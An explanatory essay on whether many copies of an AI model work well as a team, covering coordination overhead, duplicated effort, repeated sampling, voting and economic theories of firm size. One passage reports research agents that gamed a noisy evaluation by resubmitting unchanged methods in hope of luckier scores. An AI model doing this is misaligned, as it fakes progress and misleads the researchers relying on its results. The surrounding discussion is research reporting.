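| 44 | 13.6 | 19.2 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 25.2 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 32.3 |

Two hundred workers are slower than ten, and a team of more than 1,940 is slower than one person. At ten workers, though, the two columns are almost the same, so someone who measured only small teams could easily miss β and expect gains to continue far beyond the peak.

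The best team size is inversely proportional to the square root of β, so doubling it from 44 workers to 88 means cutting β to a quarter of its value. The speed-up at the peak then rises only from 13.6 to about 19. A bigger change is to remove the need for every worker to keep up with all the others. If each worker exchanges messages only with a coordinator, the number of messages grows in proportion to N, and each worker's share stays constant. But the workers may then have to queue for the coordinator, which raises α instead.

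The formula's accuracy depends on its coefficients. In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a programmer who works with coding agents estimated the peak at about five agents, but chose β partly by judgement.

### Lost coordination and lost effort

Research on human groups suggests another loss, which neither Brooks's three mechanisms nor Gunther's formula describes. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard people pulled on a rope and found that the average pull per person fell as the group grew, which psychologists call the Ringelmann effect. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) reports that Ringelmann attributed the drop mainly to coordination problems but also suspected that people were less motivated in groups.

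Psychologists in the 1970s found a way to separate reduced effort from coordination problems. They had people pull or shout alone while believing that others were doing the same. Nobody could get in their way, so any drop in output had to come from reduced effort. Output did drop, an effect usually called *social loafing*. It tends to occur where nobody can tell who contributed what. Real groups suffer from both problems, so you can't tell from a fall in output per person alone how much time went on coordination.

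### Two studies of open-source software

Open-source projects provide much larger samples than rope-pulling, because their public records show who changed which lines of code and when. Two studies used these records and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, counted the active developers and the *commits* (saved sets of changes) in each five-day window of each project's history. On average, commits rose with the number of developers to the power of 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. For the Apache web server, the exponent was 1.5, so twice as many developers made 2.8 times as many commits.

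Gunther's formula allows this only if α or β is negative, because otherwise output per worker can only fall. Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations. One person's change may lead to further changes, as when somebody fixes a bug that a new feature introduced. Contributions are also extremely unequal, and a larger group is more likely to include one of the few people who do most of the work. Under the second explanation, the gain comes from differences between people rather than from working together, and copies of one AI model may lack those differences.

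Scholtes and colleagues looked at more than 580,000 commits by about 30,000 developers. They counted the commits and measured how many characters each one changed, and they found that output per person fell as teams grew.

| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, chosen at random, with 5 to 1,678 contributors | 58 of the 100 most copied on GitHub, each with at least 50 developers over its history |
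| Team | Developers active in the same five days | Everyone who contributed in the past 295 days |
| Output | Commits in five days | Commits and characters changed in seven days |
| Total output when the team doubles | Up about 150% | Commits up about 19%, characters up about 10% |

Scholtes and colleagues argue that counting commits exaggerates what large teams produce. Developers with many colleagues save their work in smaller pieces to avoid clashing with other people's changes, so the same work yields more commits. The criticism is fair, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, because commits per person also fell in Scholtes and colleagues' own data.

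The definition of a team also explains part of the gap. A team counted over a 295-day window includes many people who did nothing in a given week. When a team doubled, characters changed per team member fell by about 45%, but characters changed per developer active that week fell by only about 22%. Even when Scholtes and colleagues counted only the developers active in a single week, those in larger groups made fewer commits each.

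The choice of projects probably explains more. Sornette and colleagues found that the gains from size were strongest in small projects and hard to sustain above 30 to 40 developers. Scholtes and colleagues studied only projects that had attracted at least 50 developers. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) cites another study in which output also rose faster than team size, and that study was limited to GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors.

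The contributors also differed. Totals in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) work out at about 525 commits per contributor in the first study and 19 in the second, so the popular GitHub projects in the second study had many more casual helpers. But when Scholtes and colleagues repeated their analysis without people who had committed only once, output per person still fell with team size.

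Maillart and Sornette object to the use of averages. When a few people do most of the work, one unusually productive person can change a team's average, making it an unreliable guide to how the others are doing. Scholtes and colleagues acknowledge that their data vary too much to predict a particular team's output, but maintain that the downward trend is clear.

The two results are compatible if developers stimulate one another in small, committed groups but not in large, loose ones. But neither study shows what happens when a manager adds a person, because the developers chose when to take part. In a busy week before a release, more of them may take part and each may also do more work. A popular project may also attract people who fix one typo and leave, which lowers the average output per developer without slowing anyone down.

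Total output can keep rising while average output per person falls, so a falling average doesn't mean that a project is getting slower. In the combined data of Scholtes and colleagues, total output still rose with team size, which shows diminishing returns rather than Brooks's law. They also cite a study of more than 4,000 commercial projects in which doubling the team did not halve the time. That is a much weaker finding than that doubling the team made projects later.

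One project in their sample, ZF2, does look like Brooks's law. Its total output tended to fall by almost half each time the team doubled. As the project grew, each developer also had to edit lines last changed by more colleagues, which fits Brooks's explanation. But Scholtes and colleagues note that new projects often begin with somebody uploading a large body of existing code. That makes a small early team look very productive, and might account for some of the fall.

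## How much of the copies' work is duplicated?

A team loses output when two members unknowingly do the same work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents working on a version of libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Both added the same check at almost the same moment and got the same score. One of them then posted a note claiming its next feature, but the other built that feature too. Within 13 minutes the pair had built two features twice, and the second version of each added nothing to the best score. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents getting stuck on the same bug.

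A second identical car factory doubles the output of cars, but Trammell points out that a second identical research team is not guaranteed to double the output of research. Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has it, so two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. The second discovery may still be useful as a check on the first, but less so if both teams have the same blind spots. Growth economists account for duplication by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ.

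### Why copies repeat each other

An AI model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Copies with the same weights and the same context have the same probabilities, so their outputs differ only by chance. If the model takes a particular approach to a problem 80% of the time, about 800 out of 1,000 copies will take it.

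Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to be helpful and safe. The further training makes duplication worse. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement by Yang and Holtzman in which it cut the number of plausible next steps from about 12 to about 1.2. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) suggests that this training mostly steers the model towards predictable paths it already had. If so, the model may still have the other paths, and a different prompt might reach them.

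In a long task, small random differences between copies can grow as each copy's context fills with its own work. But agents can also become more repetitive over time. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) tracked one research agent's ideas over 300 steps. By a standard measure, their variety fell from the equivalent of about six equally common ideas to about three. A measure of surface differences stayed flat throughout, so it didn't show the decline.

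### Many tries at a problem with a checkable answer

When a test can recognise a correct solution, the calculation for ten copies attacking one program fault extends to any number of tries. If each of k copies independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. But if each try has no chance of success, because the model lacks some knowledge or skill that the problem requires, a million copies do no better than one copy.

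*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much repeated tries helped the models of the time. On a set of real faults in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one try per fault and 56% with 250. The best system then available fixed 43% with one try. Five tries with the DeepSeek model also fixed more of the faults than one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the cost. On a set of competitive programming problems, however, none of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any, even with 10,000 tries per problem.

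Recent models still benefit from repeated tries. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models up to 32 tries at command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, a small model called Tmax-9B solved 55% with one try and 84% with 32, which is more than the 73% that the larger GLM-5.2 solved with one try. GLM-5.2 reached 92% with 32 tries.

The formula is for one problem, and it gives too high an answer if you use the average success rate across easy and hard problems. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 29 game-development tasks. The model solved 11 of them (37.9%) on the first try and 62% within three tries. If every task had a 37.9% chance of success on each try, three tries would solve 76%. The model solved ten tasks every time and eleven tasks never, so extra tries made a difference only to the other eight.

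Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that variation in difficulty always lowers the result in this way. They also show that progress slows because, after many tries, the problems that remain are mostly those with a tiny p. In their model, the unsolved share after n tries falls as n^(−α), where α is small if there are many very hard problems. With α = 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many tries.

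The point at which more tries stop helping is hard to predict. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 tries would probably fail in all of 10,000 tries, just as it would on an impossible problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that, without further assumptions, results from n tries per problem can't determine what more than n tries would achieve. A model that does better on the first try also won't necessarily do better with many. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, can raise the success rate of one try while reducing the number of problems the model can solve in 256 tries.

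### Picking the best of many attempts

Many jobs have a range of better and worse answers rather than a single right one. For example, a thousand copies might each try to make a program run faster, and the owner keeps the fastest version. If the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected best is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

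Suppose the average attempt cuts a program's running time by 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of ten attempts should then cut it by about 28%, the best of a thousand by 36% and the best of ten thousand by 39%. The last 9,000 copies add three points, which may be worth paying for if the program runs in every data centre a company owns, but not if it runs once a week.

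These figures depend on how the quality of attempts is distributed. If a few attempts are far better than the rest, as may happen with research ideas, adding copies stays useful for longer. Similarity between copies makes adding more of them less useful. If half the variance in quality comes from something all the copies share, such as a mistaken belief about what slows the program down, only the other half varies between them. The gain from picking the best is then multiplied by √0.5, or about 0.71. A thousand such copies gain 2.3 standard deviations, less than a hundred independent ones would.

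The owner also has to measure quality accurately, because the highest score is often partly due to luck. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that devised ways to train faults out of AI models, and notes that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. Some agents exploited this bias. Of 39 methods that the researchers identified as cheating, 26 came from agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which duplicates work but can look like progress.

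### Voting and averaging

Without a reliable test or score, an owner can combine the copies' answers. For a number, such as the cost of a bridge, the obvious method is to take the average. Let σ² be the variance of each copy's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent estimates would give σ²/n. The n correlated estimates are therefore only as good as

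n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand copies count as about ten, and no number of copies can count as more than 1/ρ = 10. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between copies, but if they all underestimate the price of steel, so does the average.

Voting on a single question has a different limit, because a large enough vote returns the model's most common answer even if it is wrong. Bay and Yearick found that one model's repeated answers to a fixed question succeeded or failed almost independently, with a correlation of about 0.0007, but the copies still all draw from the same distribution of answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote of a thousand copies is almost certain to be wrong. But a right answer that appears only 30% of the time will win a large enough vote if each wrong answer is less common.

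Models can find a correct answer much more often than they can pick it out from the wrong ones. When Brown and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.4% with 10,000. The best result from voting or from a model trained to score answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick analysed a smaller model's 256 answers to each of 500 problems. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but voting was right for only 45%, and it had nearly reached that level after 64 answers. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found a similar gap when models had to find the right place to click on a screen. Choosing perfectly among eight tries would have raised accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, but choosing the most central of the eight locations changed it by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

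This table compares the three calculations. Which one applies depends on how the owner uses the attempts.

| Use of the copies | 10 copies | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a problem that a test can check: chance of success, p = 0.01 | 10% | 63% | 99.996% | nearly 100% |
| Keep the best of several designs: standard deviations above the mean | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Average several forecasts: equivalent independent forecasts, ρ = 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

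Good tests therefore make large numbers of copies much more valuable. A company may gain more from turning a question of judgement into something a computer can check than from buying another thousand copies.

### How alike are the outputs?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models in *Artificial Hivemind*. Each model answered each request 50 times. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Even answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

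*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same request will look alike on this measure. Even pairs chosen because they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't explain the whole effect, since pairs in the original study were two to three times as likely to score above 0.8. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

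People have also long compared time to a river, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

Kim and colleagues studied mistakes in existing records of 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models answering 14,042. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. More worryingly,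 more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how this sameness affects a team's performance. They ran teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions, using three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). The agents either voted or debated for four rounds. Teams with identical models and instructions gained little beyond about four agents. The table gives the smallest team of each kind that matched 16 identical agents.

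| Team | Agents needed when voting | Agents needed when debating |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 16 |
| Same model, different roles | 8 | 12 |
| Different models, same instructions | 4 | 4 |
| Different models and roles | 2 | 2 |

A mixed team of two matched 16 identical agents, but this is less dramatic than it sounds because the identical teams had almost stopped improving long before they reached 16. The identical teams' score was also an average over three models, including the weakest, while a mixed team could benefit from containing the strongest. The tasks were short questions, and a team writing software for a week might behave differently. Still, the best mixed team of any size got about 77% right, against 65% for identical agents, and adding more identical agents did not narrow that gap.

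### Giving copies different work

The simplest way to avoid duplication is to assign each copy a different part of the job. This eliminates it when the work splits into separate pieces, such as checking a thousand files. Research is harder to divide because nobody knows in advance what there is to discover.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgements. The team whose agents each began with a different research direction improved faster and ended with a better result than the team without assigned directions, whose agents soon concentrated on a few approaches. Each condition had only one team, so luck could account for some of the difference.

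Chen and colleagues found no such benefit with the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Their agents worked in teams of five on ten faults in AI models, and their ideas were repetitive. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic training technique. But the variety of a team's ideas didn't predict how well it did, and assigning each agent a different direction chosen by human researchers didn't help.

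One possible reason is that these agents read a shared survey of earlier research and began every attempt with a fresh context, which may have had some of the same effect as the directions assigned to Wen and colleagues' team. Another is that trying many versions of a good method isn't always wasteful. The agents also abandoned a favourite method on two of the faults, switching to a different kind of training once it gave better results. So a measure of how similar the copies' ideas are can overstate how much of their work is duplicated.

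Assigning work prevents duplication more reliably than leaving agents to avoid each other's work. The two agents that built the same features could read each other's notes, but the notes were a poor guide to what the other would do next. *TIDE* (2026) reports that separate agents looking for problems in a set of files kept finding the same obvious ones. Telling later agents to look for less obvious problems helped in one setting and hurt in another. Removing duplicates from their reports didn't help, because it couldn't add the problems that every agent had missed.

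### Fresh starts

Another remedy is to clear an agent's context, so that its earlier reasoning no longer leads it back to the same idea. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) periodically splits an agent into several branches, each of which keeps the files produced so far but starts with an empty conversation. After a while the agent continues from the branch with the best score. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this beat a single uninterrupted run with the same amount of computing power.

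Running agents side by side without such resets has given mixed results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents raised the average best score by 21% on one task but didn't raise it on another. Their progress levelled off even when they could communicate. *AgentDiscover* (2026) found that four agents sharing a database of solutions reached good ones sooner than one agent did, which is useful on a deadline, but they had no clear advantage for the same money.

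### Different prompts, roles and models

Different instructions are easy to try, and they change the wording of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the instructions they gave models, for example by asking them to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, assigning roles also helped less than using different models.

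Mixing models reduces duplication only to a point, because companies train their models on similar data and in similar ways. Bay and Yearick cite a study that used nine different models as judges. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Combined with Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models, this suggests that a team of the best model from each company would be less varied than it appears.

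An owner can also reject unoriginal proposals. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents whose methods had to be judged novel by another AI model. The winning methods were more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a separate test of the trained models' behaviour, one novel method did much better than the usual one and the other did worse.

### Training copies apart

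A more drastic step is to train the copies further on different material, so that they no longer have the same weights. Trammell thinks today's AI teams are much less varied than human teams and that this severely limits them. A hundred Einsteins, for example, might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But artificial networks are far easier to reshape than brains, so Trammell thinks further training, including training while the copies work, should eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

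This is a prediction, and the evidence from mixing existing models gives some reason for caution. Models from different companies are trained entirely separately, yet they still make many of the same mistakes. Developers would probably have to aim for variety deliberately, whereas companies now mostly train their models towards the same standards of a good answer. Separate weights also cost more to run, because the copies can no longer share a batch. Developers can avoid most of that cost by confining the differences to a small add-on, but this may limit how different the copies become.

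Comparing copies with human teams on variety alone also slightly undervalues the copies. A laboratory that hires a thousand researchers gets a thousand different backgrounds, but it soon runs out of outstanding candidates and has to hire weaker ones, whereas the thousandth copy is as able as the first. That consistency may be worth more than variety on problems that one kind of mind can solve with enough attempts, but it doesn't help when every copy misunderstands the problem in the same way.

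## Why do human firms stop gaining from growth?

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all of an economy's production, given that moving work from the market into a firm cuts costs. Someone who buys everything on the market has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase, whereas an employer signs one contract with each worker, who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

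Coase answered that managing also costs something, and that this cost rises with a firm's size. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. He thought managers of larger firms would find each extra transaction harder to organise and would make more mistakes about where to use people and machines. Large firms might also have to pay more for talent, because some people would rather run their own small business. Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger, since it makes distant branches easier to manage. But he noted that it also makes buying from other firms easier, so it could make firms smaller if it lowered buying costs more than managing costs.

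The survival of so many firms suggests that growth has limits. *Diseconomies of Scale* points out that industries would otherwise keep concentrating until only one global firm was left. Canbäck's 2002 thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, noted that no American business had more than ten levels of management or more than a million employees, though Walmart has since passed a million. This evidence is indirect, because governments also block monopolies and a firm may run out of customers.

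Later economists tried to explain why management gets harder as firms grow, and they identified four kinds of cost. Workers' interests conflict with the firm's, messages lose information between layers of management, managers have limited time and attention, and different people know different things. Copies of an AI may avoid some of these costs but not others, so it helps to consider each one separately.

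### Conflicting interests

Suppose ten lawyers share their firm's income equally, and nobody can tell who brought in what. An extra hour of work earns the firm $200, but the lawyer who works it receives only $20. A lawyer who values a free hour at $50 will go home, even though the firm loses $200. With a hundred lawyers, the lawyer's share of the extra hour's income falls to $2.

Holmstrom (1982) analysed *free riding* in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, and Border sets out the mathematics in *Moral hazard in teams*. The members of a team divide all its output among themselves. A member has a full incentive to work only if they receive all of each extra dollar of output, and at most one member can receive that much. In a team of n equal partners, each receives 1/n of each extra dollar, so their incentives weaken as the team grows.

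Holmstrom's remedy is an owner who does none of the work. The lawyers could agree on a target for the year and hand all their income to the owner if they miss it. A lawyer whose idleness would make the firm miss the target then stands to lose a whole year's pay instead of $20. Holmstrom therefore expects firms that partly separate ownership from labour to have an advantage over partnerships. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that the remedy does not generally work when the members dislike risk. Real teams can also miss a target through bad luck, and an owner who profits when the team misses its target has a reason to make that happen.

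Firms can instead pay supervisors to watch workers. If each supervisor watches ten people, a thousand workers need 100 supervisors, 10 managers to watch the supervisors and one director, or 111 people in all. A million workers need 111,111. Both firms employ about 11 supervisors and managers for every 100 workers, so monitoring is expensive but needn't take a larger share of a larger firm's budget. It limits growth only if it becomes less effective or costs more per worker as the firm grows.

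Some evidence suggests that large teams are harder to motivate. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) shows that an employer who sees only a team's joint output can write more efficient contracts for small teams than for large ones, and reports American survey data consistent with this. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* uses payroll records from a copper mine that paid team bonuses. The mine earned less under this scheme than it could have with full information about its workers, and incentive problems and free riding accounted for two-thirds of the shortfall. That cost is substantial, but records from one mine aren't enough to establish whether it grows with the size of the firm.

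### Information lost between layers

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that firm size is limited because messages change as they pass up and down a hierarchy. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and pictures along a chain. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

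van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote Williamson's definition of *control* as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If this fraction is a at every step, then aᵏ of the original intention survives k steps. Suppose each manager has ten subordinates and each step loses 10%. Six steps separate the head of the firm from a million workers, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the workers carry out only about 53% of what the head intended.

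This loss builds up slowly. A firm that grows from 100,000 workers to a million adds one layer, so its useful output rises ninefold instead of tenfold. At that rate, doubling the workforce raises output by about 94%. Growth eventually reduces profit because each new layer multiplies the wage bill by about ten but output by only nine.

Managers can shorten the chain by taking on more subordinates, but they then have less time for each. A firm of a million workers needs six steps with ten subordinates per manager, and nine steps with five. If the extra attention in the longer chain cuts the loss at each step from 10% to 5%, about 63% of the original intention survives, compared with 53% in the shorter chain. If the loss stays at 10%, only 39% survives.

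Williamson pointed out that this loss occurs even if everyone in the firm wants the same thing. Better pay schemes can therefore reduce free riding without making garbled instructions clearer.

Other economists dispute that the losses must accumulate. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller built a model in which monitoring corrects errors, and concluded that a firm could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the model, arguing that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than the original. They seem to overlook that a director who visits a factory can compare what the workers are doing with the original order and correct the difference. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued that the limit on size disappears if workers can't tell when someone is watching them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think this result depends on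 implausible assumptions.

Experiments since Bartlett's have repeatedly found that longer chains produce more errors. But firms can write instructions down, and employees can ask when they are unsure. The experiments support the general mechanism but don't show how much a real company loses at each layer, and the 10% figure is only an illustration.

### Limited time and attention

Somebody has to read every message, even if it arrives intact. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) models managers as information processors with limited capacity. A firm can reach a decision sooner by hiring more managers, so it has to weigh their number against the delay.

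Adding up numbers is a simple example. Suppose a company needs the total of 10,000 sales figures, and a manager can add one figure in each step. Each manager first adds up an equal share of the figures. The managers then combine their totals in pairs, round by round, until one total remains.

| Managers | Steps to add their own figures | Steps to combine the totals | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
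| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 13 | 15 |

The first hundred managers make the calculation 93 times as fast. Going from 1,000 managers to 5,000 saves only five steps, because most of the time is then spent combining totals. Adding more managers can't reduce the number of steps below 15, since each step can at most double the number of figures included in any one total.

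Delay harms a firm when conditions change while managers are still working on old information. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, find that this makes large organisations less efficient, but that they also benefit from sharing information and its costs and from spreading different risks. Delay therefore doesn't always lead to diminishing returns. Another version of the paper adds that diminishing returns are more likely when a firm is short of processing capacity than when its main expense is collecting data.

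A firm can also save its managers' attention by sending them only the hard problems. *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) reviews a theory in which ordinary workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rare ones to experts. Suppose each worker meets 100 problems a week and passes on ten, and an expert needs an hour for each. An expert with a 40-hour week can support four workers. If the workers learn to solve half of those ten problems, the same expert can support eight. The firm has to weigh the cost of training many workers against the time a few experts lose to interruptions.

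Law firms provide some evidence for this theory. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fit the theory to data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers, and estimate that organising legal work in hierarchies raises output by at least 30%. The estimate therefore depends on the theory being correct. It also measures how much a hierarchy gains by saving experts' time, but not the size at which those gains run out.

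### Dispersed and specialised knowledge

A hierarchy can pass a hard problem to the right person only if somebody recognises the problem and knows who can solve it. Much useful knowledge never reaches a manager. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half-empty. Such knowledge concerns a particular time and place and is soon out of date. Statistics can't convey it to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may matter for the decision.

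Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make these decisions. They still need to know something about everyone else's needs, which they can learn from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them don't know why the price rose. Hayek was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, but the head office of a large firm has a similar problem because it often has no market prices inside the firm to guide each department.

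Hayek's argument is weaker for scientific knowledge, and he accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might command the best of that knowledge. He also supported the argument with examples instead of measurements. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, predict from it that workers specialise less in centrally planned economies, but they knew of no systematic evidence on whether workers in Eastern Europe did.

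Becker and Murphy were interested in how finely people should divide their work. Specialists get better at what they do, but each depends on more colleagues. Let B(n) be the output per member of a team of n people, which rises with n because each member has fewer tasks to master. Let C(n) be the cost per member of coordinating them. The net output B(n) − C(n) is highest where

B′(n) = C′(n)

At that size, the gain from slightly more specialisation equals the extra coordination cost. The following table uses invented numbers, with B = 40√n and C = 2n.

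| Team size | Output per member | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 100 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 225 | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| 400 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

In this example, the best team has 100 members. Before coordination, a team of 400 is twice as productive per member as a team of 100, but coordination uses up everything it makes. Halving the coordination cost would raise the best size to 400, so a moderate improvement in communication would justify a much larger team.

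The condition helps explain why most pediatricians treat many illnesses. A doctor who saw only one childhood disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors. Cancer and liver disease take a lot of knowledge to treat, so the gain from specialising is large enough that some doctors do. Becker and Murphy expect specialisation to increase as knowledge grows. They report that at most 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% of American physicians in recent years.

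These examples fit the theory, but Becker and Murphy did not measure coordination costs directly. Their C(n) also includes free riding and breakdowns in communication, so the condition doesn't identify which cost is largest. Their teams can also span different firms, as when a supplier makes doors for General Motors. The condition therefore limits how many specialists work together but doesn't determine whether they should have the same employer.

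### Why can't a large firm copy small ones?

Williamson later criticised his own theory of lost information. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he imagines two firms merging under a new head office that leaves both to carry on as before and steps in only where it expects a net gain, for example by managing their cash together. The merged firm can then do everything the two firms did, and a little more. If every merger worked like this, firms could keep merging until only one was left.

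Under a policy that Williamson called *selective intervention*, executives would send only worthwhile instructions down through the layers. Local managers would still make the decisions that depend on local knowledge, and busy executives could ignore any division that was doing well. This policy makes the earlier explanations look incomplete.

His answer is that a firm can't keep to such a policy. Suppose a manufacturer buys a supplier from the person who owns and runs it, and promises that the former owner can stay on as manager and keep the division's profits. The manager no longer owns the machines, so he or she has a reason to run them hard and skimp on maintenance. The manufacturer controls the accounts, so it can reduce the manager's profits by paying the division less for its products or charging it for more of the firm's costs. Both sides can foresee these problems, so they are likely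 to settle on a salary with regular inspections. A salary makes abuse less tempting but also weakens the manager's reason to cut costs, so the division no longer behaves as it did when it was an independent supplier.

Many suppliers are already run by salaried managers before a merger. Williamson argues that the buyer may still skew the accounts in its own favour and that promotions may depend more on office politics, but he admits that these costs are more speculative and probably weaker than at a supplier run by its owner. He therefore also considers the costs of bureaucracy. Executives overestimate how much complexity they can handle, and some interfere to advance their own aims. Firms forgive poor work more readily from their own divisions than from outside suppliers. Managers trade favours, and may keep replacing equipment in a division that ought to close. Williamson notes that economists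 had studied such failures much less than market failures.

Selective intervention can also fail because executives find it hard to hold back. *More on Selective Intervention* describes a case study of Oticon, a hearing-aid maker that tried a very flat, decentralised organisation. Its managers' interventions made the experiment difficult to sustain. A firm can protect its divisions by making it harder for executives to intervene, but this also prevents some helpful interventions.

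### Which cost sets the limit?

Economists disagree about why human firms stop gaining from growth. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, notes that Kenneth Arrow emphasised how information moves inside firms, while Williamson emphasised executives' inability to promise credibly that they won't interfere. Klein prefers Ludwig von Mises's argument that planners without market prices cannot calculate which use of a resource is worth most. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, argues that one firm can't govern all trade because nobody could leave it to do business elsewhere. The option to leave checks abuses of power and affects everyone's incentives.

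Economists also disagree about whether ownership makes monitoring easier. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart assume that a firm can audit an independent supplier as well as it can audit its own division. Williamson expects internal audits to be more effective, partly because employees have a personal interest in supporting the organisation's authority. If he is right, large firms have a monitoring advantage that partly offsets their weaker incentives.

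The evidence doesn't settle these disputes, because each study looks at one or two costs in a particular setting. The copper mine's records measure an incentive problem and the data on lawyers measure a gain from specialisation, so comparing them can't show which cost stops a firm from growing. The answer may also differ between industries. Free riding should matter more where nobody can see individual effort, and delay where conditions change quickly.

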